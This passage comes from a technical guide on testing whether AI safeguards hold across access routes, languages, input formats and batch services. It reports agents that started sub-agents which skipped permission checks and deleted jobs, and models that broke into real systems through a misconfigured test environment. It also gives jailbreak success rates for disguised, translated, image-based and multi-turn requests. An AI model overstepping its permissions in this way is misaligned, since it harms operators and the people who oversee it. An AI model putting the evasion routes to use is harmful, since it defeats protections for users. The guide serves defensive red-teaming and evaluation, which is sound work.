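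| 440 from outside Anthropic's own teams | 1.3 | 7 days | 0.01% | One in 20 years |
| 62 from outside red-teaming as well | 0.19 | 21 days | 2% | 1.4 a year |
| 62 from outside red-teaming as well | 0.19 | 35 days | 0.15% | One in 10 years |

The lapse lasted eleven months, but even the slowest of these alarms would have gone off after five weeks. Waiting five weeks instead of three would cut false alarms from more than one a year to one a decade. That matters because people get used to dismissing alarms. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in 2026, it found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives.

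The calculation assumes that flags arrive at a steady rate, but contractors probably do red-teaming in campaigns, with many flagged conversations in one week and few in the next. If the 1,197 flags had arrived in bursts of ten, a burst would have come only about every three days, and the chance of three days without a flag would have been about one in three instead of 2 in 100,000. A developer can allow for this by counting bursts instead of flags, or by measuring the longest periods without flags on a similar path where the guard is known to work.

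The other assumption is that the live guard would have flagged what Sonnet 5 flagged later. Two detectors rarely agree completely. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful. If the live guard on the feedback platforms had caught the same share of the 1,197, the chance of three days without a flag would have been about 2 in 10,000, still low enough to justify an alarm. The chance of three weeks without any of the 62 would have risen from 2% to 5%.

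A live guard may also flag more than the later review did, because it makes its own mistakes. False positives annoy users, but they show that the guard is running. If it wrongly flagged just one exchange in 10,000, the feedback platforms would have produced about 40 false flags a day, so six hours without a flag would have been suspicious.

An alarm triggered only by a drop in flags would have missed Anthropic's lapse. The guards had been off on the feedback platforms since the company first deployed them, so the number of flags started at zero and could not drop. For a new path, a developer has to use the expected flag rate from a similar path or run a separate classifier on a sample of early conversations. The developer also has to count flags separately for each group of users. If Anthropic's guard had worked for its own teams but not for the contractors, the teams' two or so flags a day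 would have hidden the lack of flags from contractors.

### Changes to Anthropic's internal safeguards

Anthropic's August report also described an incident involving an employee's unmonitored AI agents. The employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletions alerted the company, ai.rud.is noted. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Controls introduced since then would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. As of the report, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

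On 31 August, Anthropic announced the planned controls on employees' agents and said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It had already disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

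For its internal tests, the company added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training. It also searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test environment has no unintended internet access, and says it does the same check itself.

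These changes are a response to agents that act outside their assigned task. Checking an environment before each use is similar to sending a test input along a path, but it would not reveal that a contractor platform no longer had its biological guard. Detecting that still requires a test from a contractor's account or a count of the platform's unscreened requests.

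## Designing a test that compares paths fairly

Testers find weak transfer by comparing how safeguards handle harmful requests on different paths, but using different questions on each path can easily make the comparison misleading. If the chat team tests with 200 blunt questions about weapons and the voice team tests with 50 mild ones about shoplifting, the voice app could score better even if its safeguards are worse.

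### Matched pairs

A tester makes a matched pair by sending the same request through two paths that differ in one dimension and scoring both outcomes by the same rule. Sun and colleagues did this in their robot experiment, changing only the interface.

Besides the route, a chat app and an API may differ in their system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and in how much randomness they allow in the answers. The tester can copy the app's settings into the API, which isolates the effect of the route, or test each product as customers get it, which measures the difference an attacker would meet. Testing the products as shipped is better for finding a gap, and copying the settings helps explain it. The accounts need the same permissions either way. Alternating between the two paths on the same day also helps, because an update to the model or guard then affects both.

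The scoring rule needs to distinguish at least three outcomes: a harmful result, a refusal or block, and no useful answer. Recording which layer stopped each request takes little effort and makes later repairs easier. The tester also needs harmless requests of similar form and difficulty, to check that the path works and that its safeguards don't block everything.

### The same request in different structures

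In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) used matched inputs on a large scale. They narrowed mismatched generalization to the easier-to-test question of whether a model stays safe when a request keeps its meaning and only its structure changes. Structure includes the language, the number of messages, and whether words arrive as text or as pictures of text. Two sets of inputs are linked if each input in one set has a counterpart in the other with the same meaning and harmfulness. A system is safe across the link if a safe response to any input guarantees a safe response to its counterpart.

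This definition covers only consistency. A model that helped with every harmful request in every form would satisfy it, because it would never respond safely to a request in one form and unsafely in another. Test results therefore need to include the failure rate on each path as well as the difference between paths.

For the comparison across messages, the researchers started with 4,136 harmful instructions, disguised them with a word-substitution code, and sent each one either in a single message or in pieces over several. They used the code because undisguised requests almost never succeeded, and two paths that both score near zero can't be told apart. Across eight models, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in single messages and 24.1% of the time when split over several.

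Those averages hid larger differences between individual requests. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. The remaining 50% worked both ways.

To test images and translation, the researchers wrote 500 harmful instructions and tested six models. In the image versions, they put the harmful phrase into one picture or split it across several. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

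| Model | English text | Welsh text | Tamil text | One image, English | Several images, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 18% | 28% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 26% |

The weakest structure varied by model. A developer who tested only English text and single images would have rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost perfectly safe, and one who tested only translation would have missed the worst result in the table, Gemini 1.5 Flash with a single image.

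The models date from 2024, and the image comparison changed more than the medium. The image versions also included instructions for piecing the phrase together and for answering in detailed steps, which may have caused some of the difference. The threshold for success was low, since an attack counted if any run scored above zero on a 0-to-1 harmfulness scale. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a 72% success rate for single images but an average score of only 0.39, so a stricter threshold would probably give smaller gaps.

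Broomfield and colleagues then built a guard that has the model rewrite each input as a plain English instruction and checks whether the model refuses the rewritten version. The guard cut the success rate of the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. This supports their explanation, since the model often refused the same content once it was in a familiar form.

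### Cutting the number of combinations

A matched pair compares two paths, but a developer may have thousands. A developer with 5 model versions, 6 access routes, 4 input forms, 10 languages, 3 tool settings and 2 delivery modes (immediate or batch) has 7,200 paths. Testing each one with 300 requests would take 2.16 million requests.

Software testers often handle this problem with pairwise testing. They choose a set of combinations in which every value of one dimension appears at least once with every value of each other dimension. One test might combine Tamil with a cloud reseller, and another Tamil with speech. The six dimensions above contain 355 such pairs, and each test covers 15 of them. At least 60 tests are necessary, because 10 languages and 6 access routes make 60 pairs and a test can cover only one of those. Sixty are also enough if every combination is possible, but impossible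 ones, such as speech on a text-only route, can raise the number slightly. The whole set then takes little more than 18,000 requests.

Pairwise testing relies on most failures having simple causes. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) reports that 67% of failures in a NASA database system needed only one value to trigger them, and that tests of all pairs would have caught 93%. Pairwise tests did much worse on a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, finding 53% of the realistic faults that researchers had planted in 41 versions of it. Finding all the faults took tests of every combination of up to five values. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, therefore warns that testing all pairs is not enough.

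Suppose a gap exists only when someone uses one old model version, in Tamil, through one reseller. There are 300 combinations of version, language and route, and 60 tests can include at most 60 of them, so the chance of including this one is about one in five. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 300 tests, and covering every combination of four would take even more. For a system with 20 settings of five values each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 tests to cover every combination of three values and 3,019 to cover every combination of four.

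Pairwise testing has another weakness when the system is a language model. An ordinary software fault usually appears whenever its conditions are met, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. A test can therefore include the right pair of values and still miss the failure. A change of form also affects some requests more easily than others.

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how often models that answer questions about pictures fail only when changes to the picture and the question are combined. They made 20 small changes to each picture, such as blurring it, and 20 to each question, such as adding typing errors, and then tested all 400 combinations. In one case, the model answered correctly with either a slight blur or a few misread letters, but with both it changed its answer from black to brown. Two Qwen models each failed at least one combination for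 26–29% of the questions they had answered correctly under all 40 single changes, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed.

With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise sets found 53–57% of the affected questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The experiment measured correct answers, not harm, so its percentages may not carry over to safeguards. Still, it suggests that a developer should supplement any pairwise set with paths where earlier models failed. The set should also include paths that combine the most capable model with the fewest safeguards.

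*ASTRAL* (2025) proposes the same kind of combinatorial method for choosing unsafe test prompts, with dimensions that include harm category and writing style, and suggests that testers could add language as another. A pairwise set helps testers find failures, but its tests differ from one another in several dimensions at once, so testers can't tell from a failure alone what caused it. To find the cause, they go back to matched pairs, starting from the failed path and changing one dimension at a time.

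### How many requests each path needs

A small test that finds no failures is weak evidence that a path rarely fails. If a path fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. Bounding the rate at 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure.

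| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A single failure raises the requirement from about 300 trials to about 475. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the bound is good enough will sometimes pass a path that should have failed.

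The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Three hundred questions about drugs provide no bound for questions about explosives.

The trials must be independent. Thirty requests translated into ten languages give fewer than 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses a request in Spanish will probably refuse it in Portuguese too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a mathematics test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the average score, was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 points when he allowed for the shared questions. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 700 independent items. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

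*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a standard method to estimate uncertainty when a test includes several paraphrases of the same question. It repeatedly draws random samples of whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. A tester can do the same with translations and with repeated answers to one request.

### Comparing two paths on the same requests

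Matched pairs also make the statistics more powerful. Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful requests by text and by speech, with these results:

| | Harmful result by speech | No harmful result by speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful result by text** | 90 | 6 |
| **No harmful result by text** | 24 | 180 |

Speech fails on 114 requests (38%) and text on 96 (32%), a difference of 6 percentage points. The 270 requests with the same result on both paths say nothing about which is safer. Only the other 30 matter, of which 24 fail only by speech and 6 only by text. If the paths were equally safe, these 30 would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is by squaring the difference between the two counts and dividing by their sum:

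(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324 / 30 = 10.8

A value this large gives p of about 0.001, so equally safe paths would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 1,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 9.5 points. If the tester treated the results as two separate groups of 300 instead of as pairs, p would be about 0.12, and many analysts would dismiss the difference as noise. Pairing helps because some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer on any path, and comparing each request with itself across paths removes that variation. In Miller's example, where two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

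A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The tester can measure this noise by sending the 300 requests by text twice, since any difference between the two runs must be due to chance. Sending each request several times on both paths and averaging the scores reduces the noise. The tester then has to use a paired test for averages instead of McNemar's, which needs a single yes or no for each request on each path.

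A test that finds no difference between two paths does not prove that they are equally safe. If five requests failed only by speech and five only by text, the estimated difference would be zero, but the 95% interval would still extend about 2 points either way. That result would satisfy a developer who had decided beforehand to tolerate a 3-point difference, but not one who had set the limit at 1 point.

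Testing many paths can produce false alarms. With 60 comparisons and a threshold of p = 0.05, about three would look significant by chance even if no path had a gap. Repeating the comparisons that look significant with new requests is a simple way to weed out these false alarms.

### Safe, or unable to do the task

A path can look safe because the model can't do the harmful task there. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AI agents that operate phones, in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They collected 700 moments from real phone use, across more than 130 Chinese apps, when the next action could be safe or unsafe. In one, a user has asked for a song and a page requiring a paid subscription appears. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant avoids harm without showing any judgement.

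Counting only unsafe actions made a weak agent look good. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 7.9%. But Opus took the safe action in 57.9% of cases, while AutoGLM took it in 19.0% and did nothing useful in the remaining 71.5%.

The researchers then removed the screenshot from 200 of these cases for five models, leaving the task and the record of earlier steps. The figures below are averages across the five models.

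| | With screenshot | Without screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| Unsafe action | 13.0% | 4.1% |
| No useful action | 35.3% | 77.0% |

Removing the screenshot cut unsafe actions to about a third, largely because the agents mostly stopped doing anything relevant. The safe share of their relevant actions hardly changed, at about 80% with the screenshot and 82% without it, so counting unsafe actions alone overstates the gain in safety. With Kimi 2.5, unsafe actions fell from 25.5% to 10.0% of cases even though the safe share of its relevant actions also fell, from 56% to 41%.

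Translating the user's instruction into English but leaving the screen in Chinese had a different effect. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of cases with no useful action rose only slightly, from 30.0% to 32.5%, but unsafe actions rose from 7.5% to 20.5%. Unsafe actions also more than doubled for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A loss of ability can't explain a rise in unsafe actions, so this result looks much more like weak transfer.

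The "no useful action" category is imperfect because it includes anything that matches neither the expected safe action nor the expected unsafe one. In the main test, 98 of the 2,390 actions in this category were requests for the user's confirmation, which may have been sensible. Counting all 98 as safe did not change the ranking of the models.

Broomfield and colleagues found the same problem with text and images. Attacks written in Welsh or Tamil inside pictures succeeded 8.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for English. But the models properly understood only 2.8% of the Welsh and Tamil pictures, compared with 44.8% of text in the same languages. In the experiment with several messages, asking for the answer in a simple letter-shift code appeared to make no difference. Attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time with the code and 24.5% without it. Among the requests that the models understood,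 the rates were 54.1% with the code and 26.7% without it. A more capable model would understand more requests, so the apparent safety of such a path could disappear with the next release.

A path can look safe because its guard blocks almost everything. One version of NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit, blocked all the coded attacks sent over several messages but missed 51.8% of the same attacks sent as single messages. It also blocked 96.1% of harmless coded requests sent over several messages, so it was evidently reacting to the format.

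Harmless requests that need the same skill can expose both problems. If the model can't follow a recipe read aloud over a noisy line, its failure to give dangerous instructions over that line says little about its safeguards. A developer can also run the harmful requests on the same path with safeguards switched off, under a tightly controlled exemption. If the model still produces nothing harmful, it is limited by its ability, and the developer needs to test the path again whenever a more capable model arrives.

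A comparison of two paths is fairer if it includes only the requests that the model understood on both paths and reports how many were dropped. Dropping the requests it did not understand from each path separately could leave different requests on each, so the results would no longer be paired.

### Errors in translation and judging

A translation can change what a request asks for. If the translator turns "poison" into "medicine", the model's helpful answer is harmless and the path looks safer than it is. If the translation is nonsense, the model may refuse or ask what the user means. A bilingual reader who hasn't seen the results can compare each request with its translation and remove faulty pairs from the test in both languages. Speech and images need a check that a person can hear or read the request.

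Most large tests use another language model as the judge, and its errors may differ between paths. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful on both text and speech. The judge catches 90% of the harmful text answers but only 60% of the harmful speech transcripts, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers on each path. The measured failure rates would be 10.8% for text and 7.8% for speech, so speech would look safer even though the true rates are equal.

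Testers can measure the judge's errors and correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both error rates from a small set of answers labelled by people, then adjusts the pass mark for the large set that the judge scores alone. For a simple estimate, the tester can subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divide by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. For speech, that gives (7.8 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 10%, which matches the true rate. The correction works only if people label a sample from each path, because error rates measured on text would leave the speech result too low.

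Many studies skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that gave one reliability figure for all languages or relied on earlier validation in English. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in 12 South Asian languages, did better by having bilingual people check a 5% sample covering every language. Their agreement with the judge was about 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but because it is a single figure for all the languages, the judge could still do badly in one of them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test of two models in ten languages, in which human annotators also checked the judge and the organisers made the rate of disagreement between them one of the main measures.

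An AI judge's reliability also depends on the question it is asked. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges agreed fairly well across languages on whether a model had refused to help with violence, but poorly on whether an answer was culturally sensitive. A narrow question, such as whether the answer contains a usable step towards the harmful goal, is therefore probably more reliable than a request for a general rating.

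Some judging errors show up as contradictions in the results. Broomfield and colleagues reported an 86% success rate for attacks on GPT-4o written in Welsh inside a single image, but a separate automated check in the study indicated that the model had understood only 3.6% of such requests. A model can hardly give useful help with a request it hasn't understood, so someone needed to read the answers before relying on either number.

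### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of requests lets testers compare paths and repeat the comparison after an update. But real attackers reword requests that fail, and they can choose the path. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Tang and colleagues therefore present their fixed set of phone cases as a complement to tests with adaptive attacks.

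An adaptive comparison with human red-teamers can be fair if they have the same goals and equal time on both paths. Half start with text and half with speech, because what they learn on the first path will help them on the second. The tester then compares how many goals they reach on each path and how long each goal takes. Any wording that succeeds on one path is worth trying on the other, which creates a new matched pair.

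A fixed set of requests also becomes less useful once engineers have trained a guard on the requests it failed on, because a better score may show only that the guard has learned those requests. If the tester withholds a third of the requests from the engineers and replaces that third after each use, the tester can check whether the repair works on harmful requests that were not in the guard's training.

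## Testing chat apps, APIs and batch processing

Developers and researchers do most of their testing through the API, because software can send thousands of requests that way. Several studies from 2026 found that a model can behave differently in its chat app. Most of them measured accuracy or flattery. The few that recorded refusals found that the model refused more often in the app in some cases and more often through the API in others.

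### What differs between access routes

A chat app and an API may differ in their system prompts, their randomness settings, and the amount of reasoning they allow. The app may also search the web, remember earlier conversations, or run filters that the API lacks.

The model may also differ. An API model name ending in "latest" points to whichever version the developer currently serves, so the same request can reach a different model a month later. Some services also switch models partway through a conversation. OpenAI's router moves sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't test this at scale through the API. If the reasoning model handles such conversations better, API users don't get that protection. Switching models can also weaken safeguards, for example when an overloaded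 service falls back on an older model that refuses less reliably.

Resellers may introduce further differences. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, 2026) stopped using OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, because its results differed from those of the developers' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

Outside researchers can control only some of the differences between a chat app and an API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divided the path of a request into nine layers. They could keep the prompt and the visible account settings the same, but couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of a model. A developer can check this in its own logs, so its comparisons should be much easier to interpret.

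### Refusals and filtering

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of safeguards. The researchers sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through the web app and the API. The statements ranged from a question about Tiananmen Square to a request for help killing a country's leader. Human annotators and two AI judges then decided which answer in each pair was more "moderated". Moderation could be a refusal, a warning or an evasive reply. The table shows the number of pairs out of 100 in which one route was more restrictive.

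| Judge | Gemini, app stricter | Gemini, API stricter | ChatGPT, app stricter | ChatGPT, API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues concluded that the apps were consistently stricter, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. The annotators saw a difference in only ten Gemini pairs, which split six to four. A split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four if the two routes were equally strict. Claude Haiku agreed with the annotators on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which judged each answer by itself, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's app answers and 26% of its API answers as moderated. For Gemini, it labelled fewer app answers (78%) than API answers (89%) as moderated.

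APIs can have strict filters of their own. When the researchers tried to use Gemini as a third judge through its API, Google's system blocked every attempt on safety grounds.

Scarso and colleagues found a clearer difference in refusals. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnic groups and migration on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 declined in all 15 runs on the web, but through the API it gave a rating of 25 every time. GPT-5.1 Chat sometimes declined through the API, in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and 3 of 20 the following February. The Opus result shows that a model can consistently refuse a request on one route and never refuse it on another, but it comes from a single request, and giving a false claim a low rating poses little danger.

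Common safety benchmarks may provoke too few refusals to compare routes. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT and the API. On each route, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without. Only six of the 4,812 responses were refusals. The refusals came from four questions, all of which the model answered in other runs, and only one question drew a refusal on both routes. A tester who sent each question once could easily have mistaken this random variation for a difference between the routes.

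### Responses to people in distress

Models can also protect users by asking whether they are safe or telling them to see a doctor. For *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a short message in the voice of someone who had been hurt in a fight but didn't say how badly. They sent it to four models as speech through the API, as speech in the consumer app and as text in the app, collecting 30 responses for each combination. The table shows how many responses asked about the user's safety or injuries and how many advised medical care.

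| Model | Asked: API | Asked: voice app | Asked: text app | Advised care: API | Advised care: voice app | Advised care: text app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 22 | 23 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Gemini | 0 | 8 | 28 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT | 0 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Grok | 0 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

None of the 120 API responses included questions about the user's safety or injuries, though every model produced such questions in at least one version of its app. All 120 API responses included advice to get medical care, which the voice apps often left out. A developer's ranking of the access routes would therefore depend on whether it measured these questions or the medical advice.

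The zeros may partly reflect different models. For example, Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through the API and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the app. Anthropic's API doesn't accept audio, so Claude received a transcript and measurements of the speaker's voice. The 30 responses also concern a single story, so they provide little information about how the models would respond to other people in distress.

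Kirgis and colleagues studied longer conversations, in which another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Two research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did somewhat worse than the API.

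OpenAI describes the API versions in this experiment as the models behind ChatGPT. But Kirgis and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, the reseller that Scarso and colleagues had stopped using, which may account for some of the difference. They ran only 14 conversations for each model and route, and the two graders agreed only moderately, so the small GPT-5 gap is less certain than the large GPT-4o one. Neither this experiment nor the one by Lee and colleagues tested whether someone seeking dangerous instructions could get them more easily through one route than another.

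### Accuracy and flattery

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of ordinary ability, testing seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. They asked every question five times on each route, using software that synchronized requests so the app and API received them within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest drop from API to app was for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app on a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to.

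The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts barely changed the average gap, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points regardless of direction. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one case. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. A developer has the real prompts and could get closer, but these results are a good reason to test the app itself instead of imitating it through the API.

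Turning search on can change whether the API or the chat app scores higher. On the safety questions used by Encarnación and colleagues, the API's accuracy was 88.5% with search off, against 85.9% for ChatGPT. With search on, the API fell to 80.6% and ChatGPT to 84.4%. These figures measure whether a model knows what safe behaviour is, not whether it refuses to help with harm.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how often models flatter or side with users who deserve criticism. Across their measures, three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 63.8% in the app and 45.4% through the API. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API overall, and the difference was largest when the researchers presented the same conflict from each person's point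 of view. DeepSeek sided with whoever was asking in 82.3% of conflicts through the API, compared with 43.0% in the app.

Such findings may not hold even for the same model. On this two-sided test, Klem and Peters found that GPT-5.3 was 24 points more sycophantic in ChatGPT than through the API, whereas Wang and colleagues found it 3 points less sycophantic in ChatGPT, a difference that could be due to chance. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, or because of an update between the experiments. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models and found that the API versions scored lower on hostility than the apps, although one might expect the apps to have tighter restrictions.

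### Updates that nobody announces

A gap between routes can appear or disappear while the model's name stays the same. In early November 2025, Scarso and colleagues found that the average rating Grok 4 gave the pseudo-scientific argument on the web had risen from 33 to 71 in about two weeks, and that its ratings had become much more consistent. The API average stayed at about 25, so repeated API tests would have missed the change. The developer, xAI, published no documentation of it.

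A model's behaviour through the API can also change over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an August run of the same scenarios. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Safety results therefore need to be reported with the test date as well as the model name and access route.

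### Streaming and unfinished answers

Chat apps usually stream answers, displaying the text as the model writes it, and many APIs offer streaming as an option. A guard on a streamed answer has to check unfinished text, while the same guard on a batch job can check the complete answer. Checking after every token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step) catches harm early but gives the guard little context. Waiting for the full answer provides that context but lets the user read the answer before the guard has checked it.

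A guard that works well on complete answers can do badly on partial ones. In tests by Yu and colleagues, WildGuard scored 95.4 out of 100 on complete answers in one benchmark, on a measure that combines missed harm with false alarms. When it rechecked each answer after every sentence, it wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers at some point. Every extra check is another chance to make a mistake. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of safe sentences, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about a third of safe 20-sentence answers.

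Making the guard less sensitive reduces these interruptions but lets more harmful text through. On another benchmark, GPT-5.5 acting as a guard caught 23% of unsafe answers after one sentence and 73% after six. Testers should therefore save what the user saw before the guard stopped the answer. If the useful part of a dangerous answer had already appeared, the attempt succeeded even though it was recorded as "blocked".

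### Batch jobs

According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch can contain up to 100,000 requests. Most batches finish within an hour, though some take up to 24 hours, and customers can download the results for 29 days.

The companies' documentation doesn't establish whether batch requests go through the same safeguards as ordinary API requests. Anthropic states that batches support the same features as its ordinary API, but this only describes what customers can do. Its technical reference for batch results also lists an error for organisations that Anthropic has disabled for trust and safety reasons. This shows that Anthropic can block accounts, but not whether it checks each request.

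Retention rules determine what data is available for offline monitoring. Under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps none of a customer's content, but it does not offer this arrangement for batches, so it may have records of a customer's batch jobs but not of the same customer's ordinary requests. OpenAI has two arrangements that keep customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, with a rare exception for some images and files. Some of its services may still store data under zero data retention, so stored data isn't necessarily available to the people who look for misuse.

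OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* announced plans for "Private Safety Processing" for these customers, which is meant to strengthen safeguards while leaving customers in control of their information. A user wrote in *Data Retention for Batches*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI kept batch files until the customer deleted them. That may no longer be true.

None of these comparisons of apps and APIs included a batch service, so developers have to measure for themselves how well safeguards work there. Even with identical safeguards, batches give an attacker an advantage because all the attempts can run before anyone reacts. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of success, and the developer suspends accounts after ten blocked attempts. Someone using the chat app would have about a 10% chance of succeeding before the suspension,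 while a batch of 1,000 rewordings would produce about ten successes.

Because customers receive nothing until a batch ends, the developer can use a slower, more accurate guard to check every answer first. The service can then withhold the whole file if too many requests look harmful.

### Fixed output formats

API customers often need answers that other software can read, such as a single letter or a set of named fields. The multiple-choice experiment described earlier showed that asking for a letter can suppress refusals. Some services also prevent the model from writing anything that breaks the format. If the format allows only a number, a model that would otherwise refuse can't write a refusal.

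Short answers are also harder for an output guard to judge, because an answer such as "B" looks harmless unless the guard also reads the question. When Encarnación and colleagues turned search off, 39% of the API's answers to the safety questions contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of ChatGPT's.

A developer can test for this gap by sending each harmful request in three versions: with no required format, with a fixed format, and with the same format plus a field for declining. If the model complies only in the second version, it probably lacked a way to refuse, and adding the field may fix the problem. If it also complies in the third, the format itself has weakened the refusal.

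### A test plan for one model on three routes

Halden, the imaginary developer from the sample inventory, wants to compare its H3 model's safeguards in the chat app, the API and the batch service. It needs four test conditions, including two for the API, to help separate the effect of the app's settings from other differences.

| Condition | Settings | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | As customers get it | With the ordinary API, to find the gap a user could exploit by switching |
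| Ordinary API | Customer defaults | With the batch service, to find the effect of delivery in bulk |
| API set up like the app | The app's real system prompt, search, randomness and reasoning settings | With the chat app, to see how much of the gap remains |
| Batch service | Same as the ordinary API | With the ordinary API |

Before sending anything harmful, Halden sends a harmless test input through each route to confirm that the guards run. It also arranges for every response to include the model version, guard version and settings. If H2 answered some requests because H3 was overloaded, Halden reports those separately. It then forces the fallback to H2 and tests it as its own path.

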